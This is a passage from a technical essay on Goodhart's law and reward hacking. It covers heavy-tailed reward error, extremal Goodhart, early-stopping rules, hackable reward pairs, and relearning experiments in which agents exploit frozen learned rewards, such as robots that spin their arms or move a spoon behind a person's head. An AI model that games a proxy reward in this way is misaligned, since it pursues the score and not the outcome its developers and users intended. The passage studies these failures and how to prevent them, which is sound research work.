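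Ridge regression is a Bayesian method whose estimates are the posterior means under normal priors centered on zero. If the two effects came from such a prior, the even split would be right on average. It is wrong in this world, where B's special effect is zero, and it would take a very long time to learn that from the historical data.

Bastani and colleagues also built a realistic simulation of refugee matching in which no assignment could beat a random one. Standard methods reported employment gains of around 60%. (That doesn't mean that the gains reported for real matching systems were false. After seeing the critique, one of the groups behind them developed estimates that don't rely on such a model, and these did find gains.)

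*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of training language models on learned rewards, lists the conditions under which optimizing a proxy remains safe among the field's most important unsolved questions.

### When selection still helps

Even without any correction, choosing the highest estimate can be the best policy. Garrabrant's counterexample, in which the estimate and the true value are jointly normal, works because

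$$\mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \hat R = u\right] = \rho\, u$$

when both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As long as the correlation $\rho$ is positive, a higher estimate means a higher expected true value, without limit.

The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* models the estimate as the true value plus an independent error, and explains why selecting for a high estimate still tends to select for a high true value when both components are normally distributed. A normally distributed quantity that is at least 4 standard deviations above average has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above. Because large values of either component are so rare, a very high estimate most likely comes from a moderately high true value together with a moderately high error.

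With heavy-tailed quantities, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution, an extreme total most likely comes almost entirely from one component. That component is the error if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value. Optimizing works very well if the true value has the heavier tail, because the extreme total is then likely to come from the true value.

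Heavy tails also make the largest error much bigger. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that the expected maximum of $n$ errors grows no faster than $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$, where $\theta$ is 2 for normal-like tails, 1 for exponential tails and below 1 for heavy tails. With a million options and errors of standard deviation 1, the largest error is on average 4.9 above the mean for a normal distribution, 13 for an exponential distribution and 46 for a Weibull distribution with $\theta = 1/2$.

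The table shows how this affects the true reward when an optimizer keeps only the options with the highest estimates. In this example, true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5. The normal error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The other two errors are always positive and average 0.1, and the chance that the power-law error exceeds $x$ falls as $1/x^3$.

| Share of options kept | Average true reward, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
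|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 280 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1 in 9,000 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 300,000 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

More selection keeps helping when the error is normal, stops helping but does no harm when it is exponential, and gradually undoes the earlier gains when it follows a power law. Yet over all the options, the estimate with power-law error has the highest correlation with the true reward, 0.98 compared with 0.94 for the other two. Choosing the estimate with the highest correlation would therefore mean choosing the one that performs worst under heavy optimization.

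El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove the general versions of the exponential and power-law patterns and explain why power-law errors are so damaging. An option with true reward $g$ needs an error of at least $m - g$ for its estimate to reach a high threshold $m$. When a power-law error exceeds a given size, the average excess is proportional to that size. The options with the lowest true rewards need the largest errors, so those that pass the threshold overshoot it by the most on average. Among the options that pass, a higher estimate can therefore mean a lower true reward.

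*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this distinction to language models. Developers often train a model on a reward learned from human comparisons and penalize its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. If the error in the learned reward is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the true reward of the optimal policy grow without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high estimated reward but no more true reward than the original model.

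"Catastrophic" here means only that the gains disappear, so the optimized model ends up no better than the original. How bad that is depends on the original model. If it already imitates people well, the result is tolerable. The observed farmers average a true reward of 17.5, whereas a farmer who picked at random from one to twenty bags would average −38.5.

These results assume that the error is independent of the true reward. Without independence, even normal errors can stop stricter selection from raising the expected true reward. A counterexample posted with *When is Goodhart catastrophic* has normal true rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. If the two are independent, the expected true reward rises without limit as selection gets stricter. Removing the error for every option whose true reward is more than 1 from the average makes the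 estimates more accurate, but the expected true reward then levels off at about 1. This happens because a very high estimate is now far more likely to come from an ordinary option with a large error than from one with a very high true reward.

When errors depend on the true reward, selection can also cause unlimited harm instead of just failing to produce a gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true reward, but have their heaviest tails where the true reward is lowest. As selection gets stricter, the expected true reward falls without limit. Inferred rewards may well have such errors, since their largest errors are likely to be in unfamiliar situations, which can also be the most harmful.

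### What researchers have measured

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues adapted a discrete optimization method to measure the tails of the scores from reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses. They found the scores consistent with light-tailed error, since heavy-tailed error independent of the true reward would make the scores heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues cautioned that heavy tails are common in the real world and that future sources of reward might have them.

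Two years later, Zhang and colleagues also described common open-source reward models as roughly light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were trained for. To test heavier tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to a power between 6 and 10 and kept its sign. This doesn't change the ranking of responses, so a system that generates many responses and picks the highest-scoring one would choose the same response as before. It does affect training, which maximizes average reward, because a few enormous scores can dominate the average. With the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty, the transformed reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model, used as a stand-in for the true reward, rose and then collapsed. The two diverged less clearly when training used the original scores.

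In a second experiment, they trained a language model to exploit a reward model, using a method that searches for any high-scoring sequence of tokens, including nonsense. Under the same penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has, although they had not built one in. The reward kept rising as the policy moved away from the original model, but the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The setup was artificial, since the reward model received the response without the prompt, and another reward model, rather than a person, judged the results. Still, the experiment suggests that tails that are light on ordinary prompts may become heavy once an optimizer searches for high scores.

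## Why a measure that held in ordinary conditions fails at extremes

Optimizing a measure can do harm even when it is measured accurately. Suppose an AI system learns to cure cancer from records of surgeons cutting out tumors, with each operation scored by how few cancer cells remained. The system can cut with a scalpel as the surgeons did, cut more thoroughly with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid. Acid earns the highest score, and that score is accurate because no cancer cells remain.

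### Extremal Goodhart

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart. When a measure takes an extreme value, the situation may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people saw the measure track their goal.

This can happen in two ways. One is model insufficiency, where the measure is a simplification that leaves out terms that are small in the observed range but large outside it, as with the straight line fitted to the fertilizer rewards. The other is a change of regime, where the measure is right about the observed range but the goal depends on it differently beyond some threshold $a$:

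$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

Here $G$ is the goal, $M$ is the measure, and $x$ and $y$ are different offsets. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so above that speed its readings no longer have their usual relationship to wind damage. Similarly, having fewer cancer cells left after surgery means better health as long as the patient survives, but this relationship fails if the cells are removed with acid, which kills the patient.

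More data reduces the optimizer's curse because the curse comes from noise, but it doesn't fix the systematic error here. Acid would get the same perfect score even if the cancer cells were counted a thousand times. Shrinkage doesn't help either, because it corrects only for noise. A Bayesian analyst could avoid the mistake only with a prior that already allowed for scores that stop tracking health. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says the two problems differ in the way interpolation and extrapolation do, and adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

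*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example without noise. A language model gives one of three answers, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The model gives each of the first two answers 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time, so the correlation between reward and acceptability over its ordinary output is 0.88, yet the worst answer gets the highest reward. Checking a few hundred ordinary answers would probably reveal this error, but ordinary operations never include one with acid, however many are checked.

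### How a boundary turns the optimizer away from the true reward

When an inferred reward is optimized, the true reward often rises at first and then falls, although neither reward function changes. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this by the shape of the region of achievable occupancy measures. The region has flat faces, and its corners correspond to policies that never randomize. Each reward function is drawn as an arrow, as in Van Roy's picture.

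Suppose a gardening robot repeatedly chooses between watering, weeding and waiting. Its occupancy measure is the share of time it spends on each, and the region of possible measures is a triangle. The true reward is 8 for watering, 10 for weeding and 0 for waiting. The inferred reward swaps the first two, giving 10 for watering and 8 for weeding. The robot starts by dividing its time equally, then always shifts its time in the direction that raises the inferred reward fastest.

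| Stage | Watering | Weeding | Waiting | Average inferred reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Boundary | 56% | 44% | 0% | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Optimum | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.0 | 8.0 |

At first the robot spends less time waiting, which raises both the inferred reward and the true reward. Once it has no waiting time left, it can raise the inferred reward only by replacing weeding with watering, which lowers the true reward.

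The same thing can happen in larger environments. Whether it does depends partly on the angle between the two rewards, ignoring any part of them that is the same for all policies. If this angle is less than 90° and the optimizer starts inside the region, the first stretch of its path always raises the true reward. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face. The true reward can then fall if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the inferred reward and the perpendicular to the face. The robot meets this condition, since its angles are 22° and 11°. The path may reach many faces, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that the inferred reward never climbs more steeply after a turn than before it. Later stretches are therefore more likely to lower the true reward.

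To see how often this happens, they generated grid worlds, decision trees and random environments with up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to get a series of flawed rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, which shows that the effect can occur without a reward designed to fail. The figure leaves out cases where the true reward was low throughout, and it doesn't estimate how often IRL fails, because the rewards were random rather than inferred.

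### Stopping before the true reward falls

Suppose we know that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step from policy $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$ lowers the return for some true reward within that angle exactly when

$$\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\hat R}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i}\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|M\hat R\|$$

The left side of the inequality is how steeply the inferred return rises over the step, and $M\hat R$ is the inferred reward without the part that is the same for all policies. Optimization stops at the first step that satisfies the inequality. If the steepness never increases along the path, this rule gives the policy on the path with the best worst-case return over all the true rewards that the angle allows.

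For the gardening robot, the inferred reward rises by 7.5 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 1.4 along the edge of the triangle. With $\theta = 22°$, the threshold is 2.8, which is above 1.4, so the robot stops at the boundary, where its true reward is highest. If its developers wrongly believed that $\theta$ was at most 10°, the threshold would be 1.3 and the robot would continue to the corner.

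In the experiments, where the true reward was known, the rule prevented the fall in every case. But it often stopped while the true reward could still have risen. Karwowski and colleagues report an average loss of about 10% of the true reward in the random environments and 44% in a grid world with a cliff, although stopping early increased the true reward in some runs. They also give a bound on regret, but it can be loose. For the robot, the bound is 7.7, while the actual regret is 1.1 and the largest possible is 10.

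Getting the angle is the bigger difficulty, because it counts every state and action equally, including those that nobody visits. With a single repeated choice, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between the two rewards over all the options. For the fertilizer line, the angle is about 5.5° over the three demonstrated amounts and 155° over all twenty.

A commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post by the researchers, objected that the problem is about generalization, not approximation. If an estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true utility everywhere, optimizing it loses at most $2\epsilon$. The well-known failures happen where the estimate no longer approximates the true utility at all, as when Soviet factories rewarded for the number of nails they made produced tiny, useless ones. One of the researchers replied that many failures involve rewards that seem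 close on a particular set of states but are far apart by the paper's measure, an angle. The paper suggests estimating this angle from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or from expert judgments of the true reward. Expert judgments could work only if the experts also judge what the demonstrations leave out.

Another commenter noted that training a language model is probably very unlike steepest ascent through occupancy measures. The geometry of the region applies to any optimizer in a finite environment, but other optimizers may take a different path through it.

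### Rewards that never conflict

It would be safer still if raising the inferred return could never lower the true one, whatever path the optimizer took. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\hat R}(\pi) < J_{\hat R}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi')$$

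"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that when all policies are available, including those that randomize, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A pair is unhackable if switching policies never raises the return under one reward while lowering it under the other.

This happens because, unless the two rewards point in exactly the same direction, there are directions in which one rises while the other falls. From any point inside the region, even a tiny step in such a direction produces a conflict. Excluding bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the inferred reward.

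Unhackable pairs of rewards can exist when the number of policies is finite. In the paper's example, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean, and each clean room is worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never conflicts with the true one. A reward that counts only the attic does, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the two other rooms. But if the robot can randomize, the first reward also conflicts with the true one, because it scores cleaning only the attic 60% of the time above cleaning the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen every time. Skalse and colleagues prove that a nontrivial unhackable reward exists for any finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures don't all lie on one line.

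Certifying the optimum doesn't require a condition this strict. Suppose the gardening robot's true reward were 10 an hour for watering and 9 for weeding, while the inferred reward is still 10 and 8. Both rewards favor watering all the time, so optimizing the inferred reward causes no regret. The pair is still hackable, because replacing ten hours of weeding with eight and a half hours of watering and an hour and a half of waiting raises the inferred total by 5 and lowers the true total by 5.

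Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts conflicts that no optimizer is likely to come across, such as a dishwashing robot that could have solved climate change instead. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend training a policy on them in a controlled setting and checking it before deployment. The theorem rules out a guarantee that every gain in inferred return is a real gain, but it does not rule out a bound on regret.

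### What happens to a feature that the reward leaves out

An inferred reward may omit an attribute people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to an omitted attribute when all the attributes compete for the same resources.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Community well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

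Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and nothing can fall below zero. The true utility is 16. As the system shifts resources toward the two rewarded attributes, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14 at the optimum of the incomplete reward, where revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the system could reduce it further to gain more of a rewarded attribute. This result doesn't depend on the optimization algorithm or on the reward penalizing the omitted attributes.

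The harm from optimizing a reward that omits some attributes depends on how low those attributes can fall. The loss can be arbitrarily large if they can fall far enough and if changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the second condition, since each further gain in a rewarded attribute is worth less. King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, starved because he lost all his food and more gold couldn't make up for it.

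*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which optimizing their rewards can still be catastrophic.

The incomplete reward becomes safe if the system holds the omitted attributes constant, because every gain in the reward is then a real gain, but someone has to know which attributes to hold constant. Optimizing the reward is also guaranteed to raise true utility at first if the system wastes no resources and the rewarded attributes currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. In the example, revenue and engagement initially yield seven times as much as the other two attributes, but this advantage disappears when all four reach 5, where true utility peaks. People would have to recognize when the system reaches that point and stop it or change its reward by then.

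### When hard optimization stays harmless

Optimizing an inferred reward doesn't necessarily lower the true reward. If the inferred reward is the true reward plus a constant, its values are wrong but it still ranks outcomes correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that choosing the highest-scoring of more and more samples then can't systematically make the result worse.

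*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for some ways of choosing among a model's responses, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as optimization gets stronger or reverses exactly once. So if the expected true reward has risen and then fallen, more optimization won't raise it again, but if it is still rising, it may fall later.

When the goal and the error are independent and normal, as in the previous section, stricter selection keeps raising the expected goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that this remains true if the two are jointly normal and correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the error. The expected goal rises even though the correlation between measure and goal approaches zero among the selected options, which they call benign Goodhart. In their second case, the error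 has a power-law tail and is usually larger where the goal is lower. Hard selection then drives the expected goal to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

Limiting the optimizer's capabilities can also keep a flawed reward useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing a proxy unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But under the paper's assumptions, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy improves on the present situation, however little information is available.

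### When going to the extreme is the right choice

Stuart Armstrong argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that some behavior that looks like over-optimization is the best choice under uncertainty. His example is a robot that can stand in a left or right square. One candidate reward counts the turns it spends on the left, and the other counts the turns it spends on the right.

Suppose the robot gives the first candidate a probability of 51% and the second 49%, and each is worth 1 per turn. Staying on the left forever yields 0.51 per turn on average. Dividing the time equally yields at most 0.50, and less once moving between the squares uses up turns. The robot should therefore ignore a possibility that is almost as likely as the one it acts on. Armstrong points out that someone who favors the second reward would have agreed to this policy in advance, if each reward was equally likely to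 turn out more probable.

Armstrong thinks we fear such outcomes because we know things about our values that the example leaves out. One is that returns diminish, so a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with some of each. If spending a share $f$ of the time in the right place is worth $\sqrt{f}$ instead of $f$, the best policy spends 52% of the time on the left, and the slight difference in probability hardly matters.

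The argument depends on several conditions. The optimizer must average over the candidate rewards instead of maximizing only the most likely one. The candidates must be on comparable scales, so that a reward that is easy to satisfy doesn't dominate. The model must include any diminishing returns. The true reward must also be among the candidates, with no unfair penalty on its probability.

Armstrong considers the last condition the hardest to ensure, because true human values are complicated and learning methods usually favor simple rewards. Even when this condition holds, the result in a particular case can be poor. An equal mix of the fitted fertilizer line and the true reward is highest at eight bags. Using eight bags avoids disaster but yields a true reward of 16, less than the 21 the farmers got with three bags.

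### What behavior can show about these conditions

Demonstrations can reveal diminishing returns. If someone regularly makes time for both fun and friendship when they could have spent it all on one, that is some evidence that more of one doesn't make up for having none of the other. Demonstrations can also reveal that a feature matters when people give something up for it. If surgeons sometimes left part of a tumor in place to spare an artery, an analyst with a good behavioral model could infer that they wanted the patient to live, and an optimizer with that reward would reject the acid.

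Observed behavior can't show how much people value a feature if it never varied or nobody had to trade it for anything. Every operation on record took place in breathable air, so a reward that gives breathable air no value fits the records as well as one that gives it enormous value. Diminishing returns within the observed range also can't show whether a threshold lies beyond it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly criticize ordinary tests of algorithms for missing nonlinear effects that may appear only after deployment.

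Behavior also can't show that the inferred reward is close to the true one everywhere, that the angle between them is small, or that the true reward is among the candidates, because all of these depend on rewards in states the demonstrators didn't reach. But developers can directly set some of the limits on what the optimizer can do, without inferring anything about what people value.

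## What happened when fitted rewards were optimized from scratch

Researchers can test a learned reward by freezing it and using it to train a new policy from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call this relearning in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They argue that a method whose rewards fail this test has at most learned a policy, using the reward as a temporary aid.

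The success of the policy trained alongside the reward is weak evidence that the reward can train a new policy, because each version of the reward only had to improve the original policy as it stood at the time. A new policy starts from random behavior, so it passes through states that the original policy had long since stopped visiting, and it may reach others that the original never visited.

In a simulation, researchers know the true reward $R$ and can compare the original policy $\pi_0$ with the new one $\pi_1$. Relearning fails if $J_R(\pi_1) < J_R(\pi_0)$. The frozen reward $\hat R$ helps to explain why:

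- If $J_{\hat R}(\pi_1) \ge J_{\hat R}(\pi_0)$, the reward rates the worse policy at least as highly, so the reward is at fault.
- If $J_{\hat R}(\pi_1) < J_{\hat R}(\pi_0)$, the optimizer missed a policy that the reward rates higher, so the failure is weak evidence about the optimum.

With real people, researchers can still compare the two policies under the frozen reward, but they have to judge the new policy's behavior in some other way.

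### Better original policies and worse new ones

McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that is rewarded for running forward and penalized for large motor commands. A simulated judge following the logit rule compared 2,000 pairs of short segments over 50 rounds. Between rounds, the original policy trained on the current learned reward and produced new behavior to compare. The researchers varied how long this policy trained, up to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward.

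The longer the original policy trained, the higher its true return was, but the lower the true return of new policies trained from scratch on the fitted rewards. Anyone who judged these rewards by the original policy's performance would therefore have preferred the ones that produced the worst new policies.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the data had too little variety. With 1 million steps of training, the compared segments ranged from poor running to good running, but with 8 million, nearly all of them showed good running. The data then contained little evidence about how to get from poor running to good. A new policy starts out running poorly, so the learned reward may guide it badly at that stage.

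If that explanation is right, the new policies may have got stuck before reaching an acceptable optimum. We can't tell from the true returns alone whether this happened. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the reward couldn't train a new policy than that its optimum was bad.

The effect also isn't universal. In a 10-by-10 grid world with a reward for reaching one corner, training the original policy for longer didn't noticeably hurt new policies trained from scratch on the learned reward, even though that reward moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps. The distance measure ignores differences in scale and potential shaping.

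### A room that the original policy rarely entered

In a second experiment, McKinney and colleagues avoided the problem of a failed search by directly computing a nearly optimal policy for the learned reward. The agent moved in a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow doorway, and it earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original policies stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room.

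With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost nothing. The network had assigned spuriously high rewards to places in the outside room. When the reward for one of these places exceeded every reward in the inside room, the new policy went to that place.

Averaging five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, removed the failures, and every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same with one network as with five, so the usual check would not have revealed the difference.

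An idealized calculation shows why averaging networks helps. Suppose the outside room has 200 cells with a true reward of 0, the best inside cell has a reward of 2, and a network's errors outside are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The highest reward the network assigns outside will then average about 2.7, which is high enough to lead the optimizer there. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation of the errors to 0.45, so the highest outside reward averages about 1.2 and the optimizer stays inside.

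This remedy for the optimizer's curse can't correct a mistake that all the networks share. McKinney and colleagues also warn that what helped in their small environments may not help in larger ones.

Spurious rewards also occur in IRL from demonstrations. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) applied a standard Bayesian method to ten demonstrations in a 5-by-5 grid. The method recovered the average rewards reasonably well overall but gave high rewards to one corner that had none.

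### High predicted reward and low true reward

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had already seen relearning fail. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, they learned rewards for nine games from expert play and up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a simulated judge made the comparisons using the game's real score. They then froze the reward from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it.

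The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained alongside the reward, and they did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In these three games, the predicted reward rose during training while the real score fell sharply. The new agents successfully optimized the predicted reward, but it was inaccurate for the behavior they learned.

While the original agent played, rewards learned from the simulated judge tracked the real score reasonably well in most of the games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward was frozen. During joint training, the judge could mark down an exploit as soon as the agent began to use it. They froze only one reward per game, so the experiment shows that a reward from a successful run can fail, but gives little idea of how often.

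In a later study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) compared held-out accuracy with relearning on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They wrote a true reward for each task, used it to label 52,326 comparisons, and fitted a reward network to the labels. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

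| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy of the learned reward | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success of the policy trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned return of the policy trained on the learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return of the policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

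The last two rows show that, in every task, the learned reward rated the policy that failed far more often above the policy that usually succeeded, so the poor results weren't caused by a failure to find high-reward policies.

These results are the most direct experimental evidence that a learned reward can be highly accurate on held-out data and still produce bad behavior when optimized. They can't be used to estimate how often accurate rewards fail, because Tien and colleagues chose tasks in which they had found the problem.

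### Rewards that rely on incidental cues

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from in front of the face. Let $y$ be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, in centimeters, with negative values behind it. The distance part of the true reward behaves like $-|y|$, but the learned reward behaved more like $-y$. The two are equal when the spoon is in front of the mouth, but at 30 centimeters behind it, the true value is −30 and the learned value is +30. So the robot moved the spoon toward the person's head and even behind it.

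In the reaching task, the comparisons included robots that folded their arms instead of reaching, and the learned reward was correctly lower for folding. But the reward also increased with the speed of a joint, which was irrelevant to the task. The new policy folded its arm and spun very fast, which received a far higher learned reward than reaching the target.

When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, the reaching policy improved drastically while held-out accuracy rose only slightly. Across their experiments, validation error wasn't strongly correlated with how well the optimized policy performed. Some rewards with more than 99% accuracy produced bad policies, and in some cases higher accuracy came with worse performance.

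An incidental cue can also be harmless. For *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block. They trained a network on the true reward values along an expert's path, which is easier than learning from choices. They expected the network's output to depend on whether the agent had covered a goal block. Instead, it predicted a reward of about 1 whenever no goal block was visible. They confirmed this by editing the images. When they deleted the block, the network predicted a reward near 1 even though the agent hadn't reached anything. With a second block in view, it predicted a reward near 0 when the agent reached one of them.

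Michaud and colleagues then used the same frozen reward in a world that always had two goals. Its values were now wrong everywhere, about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. But reaching a goal still got the highest reward, and new policies trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. They also describe, but did not build, a world in which this reward would fail completely, one with an object that deletes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it.

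In the grid world, the agent could make a goal block disappear only by covering it, so it couldn't produce the cue without achieving the goal. The feeding robot, by contrast, could produce the cue alone by continuing to lower $y$ after the spoon had passed the mouth. The object that deletes goals would let the grid-world agent do the same. Held-out data can't show whether an optimizer can produce the cue without the goal if the two always occur together in the data.

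Michaud and colleagues also looked at two Atari games. In *Seaquest*, the reward network relied mainly on the score displayed on the screen, and its output became noisy when they removed the display. In *Breakout*, the network relied on the position of the ball, and its output stayed accurate without the score. The returns don't follow this difference:

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
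|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*, score shown | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| *Breakout*, score removed | 259 | 90 | 35% |
| *Seaquest*, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| *Seaquest*, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Agents trained on the network that relied on the sensible cue did no better on the true reward than agents trained on the network that relied on the incidental one. Inspecting which inputs a reward depends on can reveal a possible problem, but it doesn't show what behavior optimizing that reward will produce.

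### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Relearning can also fail with IRL in the same environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) inferred rewards from 100 expert runs of several simulated robots, then trained new policies on the final rewards. The new policy for the four-legged ant had a negative true return. The policies for the hopper, the walker and the humanoid stopped improving while still performing poorly.

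Sapora and colleagues trace the problem to a shortcut in modern methods. Older IRL algorithms solve for the best policy under every candidate reward, so the final reward has already passed something close to a relearning test. Many modern algorithms save time by improving one policy a little after each change in the reward. The reward then only has to distinguish the expert from the current policy, and it can stop distinguishing the expert from earlier policies. For example, once the policy stops falling over, the latest data no longer keeps the reward for falling low.

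Their three main changes were to keep the behavior of all past policies in the training data, average five reward networks trained against different policies, and occasionally restart a policy from scratch during learning. New policies trained on the resulting rewards did significantly better, given enough training time.

Adding a potential-shaping term, optimized to speed up training, produced new policies for the hopper and the humanoid that matched or exceeded the expert. Shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so the gain came from making the search easier. At least part of the earlier shortfall therefore came from failing to find an optimal policy, not from flaws in the optimal policy itself. The new policies also did better than policies that directly copied the expert's actions, both when random actions replaced 5% of the agent's choices and when the robots' limb lengths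 were changed.

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions as code and kept improving the ones that best explained expert demonstrations. The resulting rewards trained strong policies in robot simulations, grid worlds and tasks on Android phones, and people can read the code before optimizing the reward.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes a method that recovers the reward only in its final step. In maze and kitchen tasks, that reward led to the best or nearly the best performance in most settings. For two harder tasks, the evaluation tested only the reward's fit, by checking whether it rated good runs above bad ones.

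These successes hold for the optimizer and the amount of training the researchers used. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that new policies trained on repaired rewards were nearly optimal in traffic, glucose and pandemic simulations, but that the glucose policy deteriorated with much longer training.

The Arctic shipping study is a rare case in which new agents were trained on rewards inferred from real people's behavior. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues froze each reward and used it to train a new agent to sail between held-out ports of call. With the nonlinear rewards, the new agents reached their goals in about 59% of episodes, compared with 9% for random moves. A policy trained alongside one of these rewards had reached its goals in only 4%, so the usual check, which judges a reward by that policy, would have led researchers to reject a reward that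 could train a much better agent.

The linear reward, which had given the most realistic routes, did worst in this test. A sequence network with no reward predicted the ships' held-out moves best, so choosing a model by held-out likelihood would have excluded all of these rewards. The network's average log-likelihood per decision was −0.82, compared with −1.49 for the better nonlinear reward.

The study can't measure regret because nobody knows the captains' true reward. Arriving is clearly part of what a captain wants, but an agent can arrive by a route that no captain would accept. The test shows that the nonlinear rewards contain usable information about reaching a goal, but it doesn't show what else they would lead an agent to do.

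### Whether accuracy predicts the optimized result

Developers of language models usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it scores the better response higher. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well accuracy predicts the result of optimization. Most of their benchmark's 1,865 prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

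In one test, a language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions.

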